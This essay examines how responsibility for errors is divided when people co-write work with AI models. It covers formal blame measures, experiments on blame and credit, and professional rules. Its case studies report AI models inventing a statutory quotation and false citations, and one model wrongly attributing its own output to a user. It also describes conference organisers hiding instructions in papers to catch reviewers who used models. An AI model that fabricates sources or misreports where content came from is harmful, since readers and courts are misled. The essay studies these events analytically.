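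Anyone who wants to divide a fixed total of responsibility can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages how much each contributor adds to the chance of the bad outcome over every order in which they could have joined in. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies it to two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. Braking would have given the first car an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance. Even if both had braked, there would have been a 12% chance of a crash, which leaves 0.88 to divide between them. The first car's share is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because the first was better able to avoid the crash.

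In the test-set example, each of the three contributors gets 1/3. These shares are more convenient than three degrees of 1, but they depend on how many people took part. If ten reviewers had also read the report and any of them could have stopped the error, each of the 13 contributors would get 1/13. The editor's share would drop from 33% to 8% for the same work. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, all 13 would have degree 1.

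### Blame and what the editor knew

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility that someone could have expected before acting. To calculate it, one multiplies the person's degree of responsibility in each situation they considered possible by the probability of that situation, then adds up the results. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If nobody knows who has the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

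The editor's relevant action is signing the report without a warning. Signing does no harm if the two test sets are equally hard, but if they are not, the editor's degree of responsibility is 1. The editor's blame therefore equals the probability, as the editor judged it before signing, that the sets differed in difficulty. Suppose an editor who had only the researcher's assurance would have put this probability at 5%, and one who had also read the caveat that nobody checked the difficulty would have put it at 30%. Reading the caveat then raises the editor's blame from 0.05 to 0.30.

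However, an editor who skipped the caveat could truthfully report a belief of 5%, and so get less blame for reading less. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar problem with a doctor who gives a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if it is based on what the doctor believed. A lawyer could reply that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high if it is based on what the doctor would then have known. An editor who had compared the two files would have known that the second set was easier, so the editor's blame is 1 by this standard. The formula doesn't determine which standard is right.

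Blame in this sense is also narrower than moral blame, since Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had.

### How much the automation leaves to the person

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility applies to one known set of actions and one outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that this is of little use to someone designing a system, who needs to know how much a person will contribute on average. Their measure is

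H(Z|Y)/H(Z)

where Y is everything the automation produces and Z is the final action. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no decision that could equally go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a decision that is certain has 0. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the final action once the automation's output is known. The score is 0 if the output settles the action, and 1 if the two are unrelated.

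Suppose a model reads many draft conclusions and recommends publishing half of them. An editor follows most of these recommendations but reverses 5% at random. Half the final decisions are still to publish, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains given the recommendation is

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

so the editor scores about 0.29. An editor who reverses 1% scores about 0.08.

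These scores measure an editor's influence, not how carefully the editor works. Suppose 1% of the recommendations are wrong, split equally between the two options. A careful editor who checks every case and reverses only the wrong ones scores 0.08 and leaves no errors. An editor who reverses 5% at random scores 0.29 and raises the error rate from 1% to 5.9%, because nearly all the reversed recommendations were right. An editor who ignored the model and tossed a coin would score 1, the maximum. An editor who reversed every recommendation would change every decision but score 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict the result.

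Douer and Meyer want the score to help designers notice when someone's role gives them little effect on the outcome, not to grade the person. In their simulated weapon system, the operator makes the final decision. Yet if the automation is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, a rational operator's score falls below 20%. They conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, since the human may get the blame for results that the automation largely determined.

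A low responsibility score can be a sign of good judgement. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students sorted simulated factory items into intact and defective with help from a classification system. When the students were poor at the task and the system was accurate, the best use of the system would have given them a score of 12%. They scored 46% because they overestimated their own ability, and they sorted less accurately than the system would have done alone. The best score also depends on whether the system is set to avoid the same mistakes that the person wants to avoid. For equally poor students, the paper's model predicts a best score of 73% if the system's threshold reflects very different priorities. An editor who worries more about overclaiming than an AI model's developer did may likewise have good reason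 to overrule the model, even if it is accurate.

ResQu needs a long series of similar decisions by a person whose habits stay much the same, and most analyses don't involve one. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) proposes a related measure for a single text, I(x,y)/I(y), where I(x,y) is the information that the person's input x shares with the output y, and I(y) is the total information in y. This measure is a poor guide to errors because a short sentence can do a great deal of damage. In the invented replay counts, the original model produced flawed drafts 15% of the time with a true statement about the test sets and 85% of the time with a false one. Raising the probability of a conclusion that much takes only about 2.5 bits of information, while a report of several pages probably contains hundreds.

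### Judging a single decision

A single error provides no series of decisions to average over, so Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two other measures for such cases in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*.

The first is the person's share of the information behind the decision. It compares what a rational person would have believed from the system's output alone, from their own observations alone, and from both together. The closer the combined belief is to the one based on their own observations, the larger the person's share. In one example, a system's warning would by itself justify a 72% belief that a problem is real. The person's own observation would justify only 1%, and the two together would justify 8%, which makes the person's share 79%.

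The second measure is how reasonable the action was, given that combined belief. It is

e^(U − U*)

where U is the expected payoff of the chosen action and U* that of the best available one. The user in the example ignores the warning, which has an expected payoff of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for acting on it. That was the best choice, so it scores 1, even though the warning turned out to be right. A person can therefore supply most of the information, make the decision, see it end badly and still have acted reasonably.

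By contrast, the editor in the test-set example, who opened neither file and relied on the draft, has a share of 0. This does not excuse the editor, whose share is 0 only because they did not look. The second measure takes this into account. Suppose comparing the files has a payoff of −1 and signing a faulty report has a payoff of −20. With a 30% chance that the sets differ, signing at once has an expected payoff of −6, against −1 for comparing the files, so signing scores e⁻⁵, or less than 0.01. With a 5% chance, both options have an expected payoff of −1, so signing would have been reasonable if the caveat had not given the editor reason to expect a higher chance.

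However, the exact score means little because it depends on the units. Counting the same costs in units ten times as large changes the payoffs to −0.6 and −0.1, and signing then scores 0.61. An investigator can use the measure to find the best action, but shouldn't give much weight to how far below 1 a worse action scores.

### The cost of checking

People don't usually blame someone for failing to take an extremely costly precaution. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give the example of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Their formula is

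blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost)/N

where δ is how much more likely the bad outcome was, as far as the person could tell, than it would have been under an alternative action. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost, or 0 if it was no dearer. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes cost matter less. The person's overall blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative.

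Suppose again that the editor saw a 30% chance of error in signing at once. Comparing the files would have taken half an hour and cut this to 3%, so δ is 0.27. If N is 10 hours, the editor's blameworthiness is 0.27 × 0.95, or about 0.26. Testing both versions of the system on the same questions would have removed the risk but taken nine hours, which gives 0.30 × 0.1, or 0.03. The editor's score is the higher of the two, 0.26, for not doing the quick check. Doubling N leaves that figure almost unchanged but raises the one for the slower test to about 0.17. The choice of N therefore matters a lot only when no quick check was available.

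Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, build on this formula to study systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the others to a person. To judge the decision to use such a system, they compare its error rate with that of a person working alone, and reduce the difference to account for the cost the system saves. They then assign responsibility for each error by asking whether the person would also have made it alone and whether the AI had asked for help. They tested this method on chest X-rays, with a stronger AI model standing in for the doctor.

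| Would the "doctor" alone have made the error? | Did the AI ask for help? | Errors | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 | The doctor |
| Yes | No | 83 | The AI and whoever designed its rule for asking |
| No | No | 73 | The AI and whoever designed its rule for asking |

The 83 cases in the middle row are the most debatable. Asking for help would not have prevented these errors, because the stand-in doctor would have been wrong too. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin still assign them to the AI and the designer, because they hold that a trustworthy AI should ask for help when it might be wrong. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the failure to ask a degree of responsibility of 1/2, since asking would have mattered only if the doctor had also read the X-ray correctly.

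In the test-set example, the drafting model's caveat was a kind of request for help. The framework makes the editor responsible if they would have made the same mistake without a draft. But an editor who had started from the files might well have noticed that the second set was easier. In that case, the AI flagged an error that the editor would have avoided working alone, and the framework has no category for this. It assumes that a person who takes over a case decides it as well as if the AI had never been involved. Studies of automation bias give good reason to doubt that, so such errors may be common in co-written analyses.

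### Where the measures disagree

The table gives the editor's scores in the test-set example, using the invented figures above.

| Measure | Editor's score | What an investigator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's responsibility | 1 | Which changes would have prevented the error |
| Chockler and Halpern's blame | 0.30 or 1 | What the editor believed, or should have known |
| Shapley value | 0.33 | What would have happened under each combination of changes |
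| ResQu | No score | A long record of similar decisions |
| Share of the information | 0 | What the editor knew independently of the draft |
| Reasonableness of the action | Under 0.01 | The editor's options, with their risks and payoffs |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness | 0.26 | The same, and how much weight to give to cost |

Some of these scores are compatible, because the editor contributed no independent information and it was unreasonable not to, given the caveat. But the scores of 1 and 0.33 reflect a disagreement about whether other people's failures make the editor less responsible. It is hard to see why they should, so the Shapley value seems better suited to dividing a bill than to judging the editor's conduct.

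Replay tests can supply some of the data, but they can't show what the researcher believed. In the invented counts, replacing the false statement in the prompt with a true one lowered the chance of a flawed draft by 70 percentage points. If the researcher knew that the second set was easier, δ is 0.70, but if the researcher thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that it was, δ is 0.07.

The scores also depend on how one describes the error. If the error is that the signed report contains an unsupported conclusion, with or without a warning, then keeping the caveat would not have prevented it, so the degree of responsibility for deleting the caveat drops from 1 to 0. Signing the report still has degree 1. An investigator should therefore choose a description before calculating the scores, or they will be tempted to pick the one that gives the answer they expect.

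Even an agreed score would not determine who ought to answer for the report. The head of a laboratory could score 0 on every measure for a report that only the editor saw, but still have to answer for it because they had promised to correct any faulty report the laboratory issues. The measures also rely on prior judgements about duty. The editor's blame is 0.30 or 1 depending on whether editors ought to compare the files, so the formula can't determine whether they ought to.

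An organisation can avoid some of these disputes by deciding in advance who has the final say. Naumov and Tao (2025) prove in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that two agents making a decision can avoid diffusion of responsibility only if one of them decides alone, and that a larger group can avoid it only by electing one member to decide alone. Giving the editor sole power to approve a report would make it clear whom to ask for an explanation. But it would not help the editor see how the model reached its conclusion, and nobody else would have the power to stop an error that the editor missed.

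## Do people feel or assign less responsibility when an AI shares the work?

In most experiments so far, participants held a person slightly more responsible for a bad outcome if that person worked with an AI instead of a colleague. But this doesn't mean that people check an AI's work more carefully.

### Three ideas with different predictions

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when people feel less responsible for a task because others share it. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané ran the classic experiment in 1968. Students talking over an intercom heard what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. If sharing the work with an AI model has the same effect on an editor, the editor will check the model's draft less.

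In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four obstacles to holding anyone accountable for harm that involves computers. So many people contribute to a system that no single person seems to have caused a failure. Developers treat bugs as inevitable, users blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while denying liability for it. On this account, perhaps nobody would answer for the error in the test-set example. The researcher could point to the draft, the editor to the researcher's assurance, and the model's developer to a notice that the model makes mistakes.

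The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", expected blame to fall on the nearest human, even one who barely controlled the system. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation. *What's my role?* (2024) examines how problems in an AI system's development can leave its operator bearing the risk. One of its cases is the collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian.

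All three could be right about the same report. The editor might check less because a model wrote the draft, and readers might then blame only the editor, without holding the model's developer accountable. So it matters whether a study measures how responsible people feel, whom others blame, or how much anyone checks.

### Sharing a mistake with an AI instead of a colleague

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 participants. Participants imagined a two-member team processing loans at a bank, made up of one person and either an AI system or a second person. They read that an audit had found the team responsible for a mistake, but were not told which member had made it. They then divided responsibility with sliders from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the first person was fully responsible.

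| Mistake | Person judged | Paired with an AI | Paired with a colleague | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| Falsified client finances | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| Loans too large to repay | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| Discrimination | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
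| Discrimination | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. (The paper also gives 65.6 for the first figure in the second row, but only 64.6 fits its other statistics.)

The person's share of the responsibility was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI partner in every comparison. This held even when participants were judging themselves, which is surprising because people tend to avoid blaming themselves. Participants still gave the AI between 35% and 52% of the responsibility, so they didn't treat it as a mere tool.

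Nyilasy and colleagues think the person's share of responsibility rises with an AI partner because people see an AI as less autonomous than a colleague. In the second experiment, ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which an AI partner raised the person's share. However, participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so they may have chosen ratings that justified their earlier answers. Ratings of the partner's mental abilities, such as telling right from wrong, did not explain the effect. The researchers also did not preregister the experiments, meaning they did not publicly commit to their analysis in advance.

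The sliders make it hard to tell whether anyone felt more responsible. Someone might feel equally guilty in both situations but think it odd to blame software. They could express that only by moving the slider towards the person.

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that participants should have split responsibility evenly, since the story gave no reason to blame either member. Even if an AI can't be blamed, that doesn't justify transferring its share to a person who may have done nothing wrong.

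These experiments compared working with an AI to working with a colleague, and no participant imagined making the decision alone. They therefore did not test whether people feel less responsible in a team than by themselves, as diffusion of responsibility predicts. Working with an AI may still reduce a person's sense of responsibility, though by less than working with a colleague does.

### Does following an AI's advice earn leniency?

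*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports an experiment in which decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some decided without any help, while others first read advice from a person or from GPT-4 recommending one of the two options. Another 633 people could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each kind of decision-maker, who would lose three points for every point spent. The points were worth real money, and the researchers carried out a random sample of the punishments.

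| What the advice recommended | Punishment for a selfish choice, human advice | Punishment for a selfish choice, AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping everything | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Giving to charity | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice. Following selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether the advice came from a person or an AI. The experiment was large enough to detect a one-point difference between human and AI advice, and the 95% confidence interval suggests that any real difference was at most about a third of a point.

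Evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser. When a decision-maker followed selfish advice, evaluators assigned 37.8% of the responsibility to a human adviser and 35.7% to an AI. The AIHR experiments also found that people hold an AI less responsible than a human in the same role, but the difference there was much larger. Leib and colleagues describe their result as exploratory and suggest that the scale may have led evaluators to treat responsibility as a fixed total to divide, whereas the punishment question was only about the decision-maker. The sliders in the AIHR experiments could have had the same effect.

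Evaluators spent 6.03 points punishing someone who made the selfish choice after an AI had recommended giving to charity, compared with 5.41 when there had been no advice. By analogy, people may blame the editor in the test-set example more for deleting the caveat than they would if the draft had never contained one. The analogy is loose, because the evaluators were punishing selfishness, whereas the editor made a mistake.

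There is less evidence on how responsible people feel after taking advice. Leib and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which people felt they shared responsibility with an AI adviser as much as with a human one. They also cite a study of experienced managers, who preferred human advisers to algorithms when they wanted to share responsibility for a decision. The managers may have expected to be able to shift less of the blame to an algorithm.

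### Delegation and dishonesty

Delegating work to a model, such as having it draft an analysis, may loosen moral restraint more than taking advice does. Leib and colleagues summarise experiments by Köbis and others in which people could earn money by lying. People were more dishonest when they delegated the task to an AI than when they did it themselves. They were also more dishonest when they instructed the AI by setting a goal or choosing its training data than when they wrote explicit rules.

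Leib and colleagues attribute the second result to ambiguity, which gives people an excuse. Someone who tells an AI to maximise profit has not told it to lie, even if lying is the obvious way to maximise profit. Similarly, the researcher in the test-set example could ask for the strongest case that the training change worked without asking the model to ignore the difficulty of the test sets.

This seems to conflict with the AIHR experiments, where people accepted more responsibility when an AI shared the work. But the delegation experiments measured what people did when they could profit, while the AIHR experiments measured what people said after imagining that an audit had exposed a mistake. The same person could use an AI as cover and still accept the blame once somebody found out.

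### Credit for an AI's contributions

If people divided responsibility to suit themselves, they would take credit for an AI's good work and blame it for the bad. The evidence on credit fits the first prediction. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company, who imagined writing something at work with either an AI system or a colleague and chose how much authorship credit their partner should get for 18 kinds of contribution.

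In nearly every case, the AI got less credit than a colleague who had made the same contribution. On average, a colleague who corrected spelling and grammar got an acknowledgement, while an AI that did the same got nothing. A colleague who removed less important ideas was credited as a secondary author, but an AI got only an acknowledgement. For some contributions, including checking facts and adding new ideas, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

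An earlier study, published by Draxler and others in 2024 and described by He and colleagues, found something similar when participants actually wrote postcards to a friend. Participants were less likely to declare an AI's help than another person's, although they did not consider themselves the AI text's owners or authors. The researchers called this the "AI ghostwriter effect". In their two experiments, 43.3% and 61.5% of participants nevertheless thought that disclosing an AI's involvement should be mandatory.

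The AIHR results do not fit the second half of the self-serving pattern, because people also blamed an AI less than they blamed a colleague. A simpler explanation for both sets of results is that people see an AI as less of an author and less of a culprit than a person. This is only a plausible reading, because different people answered the questions about credit and blame. If it is right, anyone who signs an analysis co-written with an AI can expect more of the credit if it succeeds, and more of the blame if it fails, than if they had written it with a person.

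### Misremembering who had the idea

Investigators often ask the people involved who introduced an error, but honest people may not know. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), 184 participants produced 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, along with a sentence explaining each idea. A chatbot supplied half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so either, both or neither could come from it. About a week later, participants reread the sentences and tried to remember where each idea and sentence had come from.

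| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When participants had put the AI's idea into their own words, they usually wrongly claimed the idea as their own, perhaps because they remembered writing the sentence. On average, they rated their certainty about the source of these ideas at 80 out of 100. They were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so an investigator would learn little by asking whether they were sure.

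Suppose a researcher writes down equal numbers of their own premises and an AI's, and remembers where each came from as accurately as these participants did. The researcher would claim about 92% of their own premises and 62% of the AI's, so about 40% of the premises they claimed would have come from the AI. When they attributed a premise to the AI, they would be right about 83% of the time. An honest "it was my idea" is therefore weaker evidence than an honest "the model suggested it", although people are also more tempted to blame the model falsely.

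The researcher who typed the premise about comparable test sets into the new prompt may sincerely accept blame for it even if it came from the model a week earlier, and only the saved conversation would show where it came from. Zindulka and colleagues raise the similar possibility that people who find an AI's mistake and misremember it as their own will think less of their expertise.

The participants produced dozens of brief ideas in one sitting, and people may better remember a premise they have worked with for days. But the premises that cause errors are often ones nobody thought about for long.

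### Blame for unreviewed safety documents

The AIHR sliders let people assign responsibility only to the AI or the person working with it, but people sometimes blame neither. TRADESAFE, which sells workplace safety equipment, surveyed 514 American workers in industries such as manufacturing and construction in September 2026. Tilo (2026) reports the results in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* Each worker read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of a safety procedure that contained a mistake.

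| How the company produced the procedure | Blamed company leadership or the safety department |
|---|---|
| AI draft, no review | 56% |
| Written by a person | 49% |
| AI draft, then reviewed | 39% |

When the unreviewed AI draft led to a serious injury, only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document. The idea of a moral crumple zone predicts the opposite. *Disconnected AI* (2025), from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, likewise tells companies that consumers harmed by an AI system are most likely to blame the directors, executives and managers of the company that used it.

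If about 171 workers read each version, the seven-point gap between the unreviewed AI draft and the human one could easily be chance, but the 17-point gap between the unreviewed and reviewed AI drafts probably isn't. Workers may have shifted some blame to the reviewer, who would then be taking blame in the company's place, but Tilo does not report whom the others blamed. The respondents were workers, so they may also have sympathised with the employee.

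### Feeling responsible and checking the work

The same survey suggests how a company can publish a document that nobody has checked. In it, 74% of company leaders said that somebody independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents before use, but only 23% of safety professionals said so. In EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026), TRADESAFE's vice president, Herbert Post, said that leaders may presume somebody checked a document when the people closest to the work know that nobody did. That would be diffusion of responsibility, but the two groups may have answered differently because they worked for different companies.

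In a survey of more than 1,000 American workers, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it (Trade and Industry Development, *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output*, 2026). The survey came from a company that sells an AI tool for writing résumés. The figure would also be more informative if we knew how often the same workers check their colleagues' writing.

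Most of the apparent conflicts between these studies disappear when we separate how responsible people feel, how much blame they assign, and how much effort they make. People can accept more responsibility when working with an AI than with a colleague and still check the work less than they would alone. Automation bias could also produce this result, because someone who feels fully responsible for a report may still trust the draft too much to open the files.

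The evidence for these distinctions is uneven. In all four AIHR experiments, the survey on credit and the question about safety documents, people responded to imagined situations. People may say they would take responsibility when they have nothing to lose, but defend themselves when their job is at risk. The advice experiment put real money at stake, but its evaluators were judging strangers.

Researchers could run a better test by giving editors a flawed draft with its data files, telling some that an AI wrote the draft and others that a colleague did. A third group would write the analysis themselves, using the same files. The researchers could record who checked the draft against the files. After revealing the error, they could ask the editors how responsible they felt and have other people decide how much of the editors' pay to deduct.

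## Who answers for the error under professional and publishing rules?

Under most professional and publishing rules, whoever signs a text answers for all of it, including the parts an AI wrote. These rules assign accountability by role, so readers can tell who must explain an error before anyone knows who caused it.

### Whom the rules bind

Two large machine learning conferences have such rules. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) requires authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and makes them responsible for its output. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) holds reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, whatever tools they use, and can discipline them for including fabricated model output.

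The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), explaining how its existing codes of conduct apply to AI. Because AI has no legal personality, accountability stays with people and firms. The SRA (2026) also updated its supervision guidance in June, after a Court of Appeal ruling on what unregulated staff may do in litigation. According to *Lawyers Covered* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm RPC, the guidance makes clear that a supervision structure on paper is not enough.

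In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards published a policy on AI in April 2024. Ashoo quotes its recommendation that physicians be "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any resulting harm. The federation accepts that physicians may not be able to explain how an AI system reached its recommendation, but still expects them to justify the decisions they base on it.

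| Rule-maker | Who must answer | For what |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Authors and reviewers | Whatever a model produces for them |
| ICML | Reviewers | The whole review |
| SRA | Solicitors | Their own work, however they prepared it |
| SRA | Supervisors | Work that others do for them |
| SRA | Firms and their managers | Effective supervision and compliance |
| Federation of State Medical Boards | Physicians | Harm from their use of AI |

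None of these rules binds the company that developed the model. The SRA's codes extend responsibility furthest up an organisation. Under similar rules, the editor in the test-set example and a head of laboratory who supervised the editor would both answer for the signed report.

### An invented rule in a letter to a court

The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to New Law Journal. In a court ruling from that period, *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, Mullen (2026) traced a false statement of law through 59 pages of a junior solicitor's conversations with an AI model, showing in unusual detail how such an error happens.

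The law firm Pinsent Masons asked the court to replace an insolvency practitioner in several cases and release him from liability. Mullen, the judge, asked what power the court had to grant that release in liquidations. The firm replied with a quotation it attributed to rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules, which seemed to settle the question. The quoted words appear nowhere in the rules, and the real rule 12.37(5) is about who may apply.

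The junior solicitor had asked the firm's AI model the judge's question, and the model invented the text. Its answers repeatedly included advice to check the wording on the government's legislation website, but the junior apparently never did. A partner approved the letter without checking the quotation. A senior associate then gave the letter only a cursory look because the partner had already approved it. Neither knew that the junior had used AI.

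Shortly before sending the letter, the junior asked the model where the quotation came from. The model's reply attributed it to the junior, but the saved conversation shows that the model had generated it ten days earlier. An investigator who relied on that reply would have blamed the wrong contributor. The junior called the text a paraphrase and removed the quotation marks, but left the words "provides as follows" in front of it.

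When Mullen asked about the missing text, the firm sent a second letter describing the text as a summary of several provisions. The model had first drafted a reply admitting that the text did not exist, but the junior asked it instead to explain why the firm had cited the rule, and it did. The senior associate asked where the text had come from, accepted the junior's answer that it was a summary, and approved the letter. Mullen concluded that the firm had come up with this rationale afterward.

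The model introduced the error in the first letter, and three solicitors missed it. The second letter was more the solicitors' doing, because by then the junior had the real rule and had read the model's admission.

Mullen publicly admonished the firm, the partner and the senior associate. The firm had already reported itself to the SRA and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs. Mullen found the junior's conduct "very troubling" but did not name the junior, who had not given evidence. The judge decided that contempt proceedings would be disproportionate and left the SRA to establish whether the junior had honestly believed the letters.

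The two supervisors therefore answered in public for work done under them, while the person who ignored the warnings remained anonymous. This makes sense as a way to hold supervisors accountable, but it doesn't show who was most to blame. Mullen examined the cause closely but made no final findings, because nobody had cross-examined the witnesses or heard from the junior.

### A consulting report with no named author to ask

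In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI writing and false citations, later checked the report's 45 citations. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* reports that five were accurate. Another 28 led to an identifiable source but had false details, usually a paraphrased title. The other 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero also compared the 33 identifiable sources with the claims they were cited to support.

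| Citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Inaccurate but traceable | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the inaccurate ones. Correcting the titles would therefore have left much of the problem in place. In one case, KPMG cited a source about human "agents" as evidence that a company used AI agents.

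The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* reports that UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that KPMG's AI report misdescribed their use of AI. KPMG withdrew the report and said it was investigating. By then, trade publications, a Czech newspaper and chatbots had repeated some of its claims.

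It is still unclear who or what wrote the faulty passages. GPTZero infers from the pattern of mistakes that an AI research tool produced them and that nobody checked the result, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system and the extent of its involvement as unconfirmed. KPMG does not appear to have published its findings or publicly disciplined anyone. A spokesperson said the firm expects its people to validate content and verify sources. That statement leaves unclear whether anyone had the job of checking this report or the time to do it.

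The organisations misdescribed in the report knew where to complain because KPMG's name was on the cover, and the firm did remove the report. But accountability also includes explaining the error, and KPMG, which signed as a firm, has so far explained much less than the named solicitors did to the court.

### Papers rejected because of their authors' reviews

ICML assigned each reviewer for its 2026 conference to one of two policies. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. Reviewers stated a preference, and nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A.

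The organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF that told any model reading it to include two phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. A person then inspected every flagged review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers under Policy A had used a model in 795 reviews. The organisers deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers. They estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

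This is strong evidence that the reviewers broke their agreement, but not that their reviews were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues say they did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. They acknowledge that the method mainly catches people who paste a model's output into a review. A reviewer who reworded a model's objections without understanding them could easily have escaped detection.

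The penalty also fell unevenly. Under ICML's rules, each submission has a designated reviewer, and if that reviewer fails in the role, ICML can reject all of that person's papers. The other 108 flagged reviewers lost no papers because they were not the designated reviewers for any active submission. Co-authors of the penalised reviewers, however, lost papers over reviews they had not written. A supervising solicitor can at least ask to see a junior's draft, but co-authors normally have no right to read one another's confidential reviews.

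### Should people answer for errors they could not detect?

The case for holding the signer responsible is partly practical. If a text is wrong, readers know whom to ask and don't have to wait for an investigation. The signer knows in advance that they will have to answer for errors, so they have a reason to check. In the insolvency case, checking would have taken a few minutes, and there was no opposing party to notice the mistake if the firm didn't. Mullen quotes *Ayinde*, a 2025 High Court ruling, which compares relying on AI research to relying on a trainee's work; the lawyer has to check both.

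But many errors are much harder to find than a rule that doesn't exist. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that AI makes it easier to produce more text and decisions, but checking each one still takes attention and expertise. As a result, the person assigned to review them can no longer do so properly, despite still being responsible for it. One of its examples is a system at the insurer Cigna that reportedly let physicians deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

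The same thing could happen to a research group. Suppose its editors have 40 hours a week to check 20 reports, or two hours per report. If AI drafting raises output to 100 reports a week, they have 24 minutes for each. Every report is still signed, but the signature is much weaker evidence that someone checked the report carefully.

Studies of reviewing support this objection, finding that people miss many errors in AI text even when they are looking for them. Ashoo says the medical boards' expectation made sense in 2024 but questions whether physicians can still meet it.

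The objection is stronger against punishing signers than against making them accountable. It is reasonable to make an editor explain and correct an error that nobody could have detected, but unfair to discipline the editor for missing it. Courts can make this distinction because the factors listed in *Ayinde* include how the false material came before the court and whether the lawyer promptly gave a full and truthful explanation. The medical boards' recommendation, at least in the sentence Ashoo quotes, makes no such distinction.

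Another response is that people shouldn't sign what they can't check. Sometimes the signer can do this by claiming less. The editor in the test-set example could have signed a report that gave the two rates without naming a cause. But an employee with a quota may not be free to refuse, and Ashoo asks why a physician would use AI at all if verifying its answer means redoing the work. A strict rule could also keep people from using drafts that are more accurate than their own because they can't verify every step.

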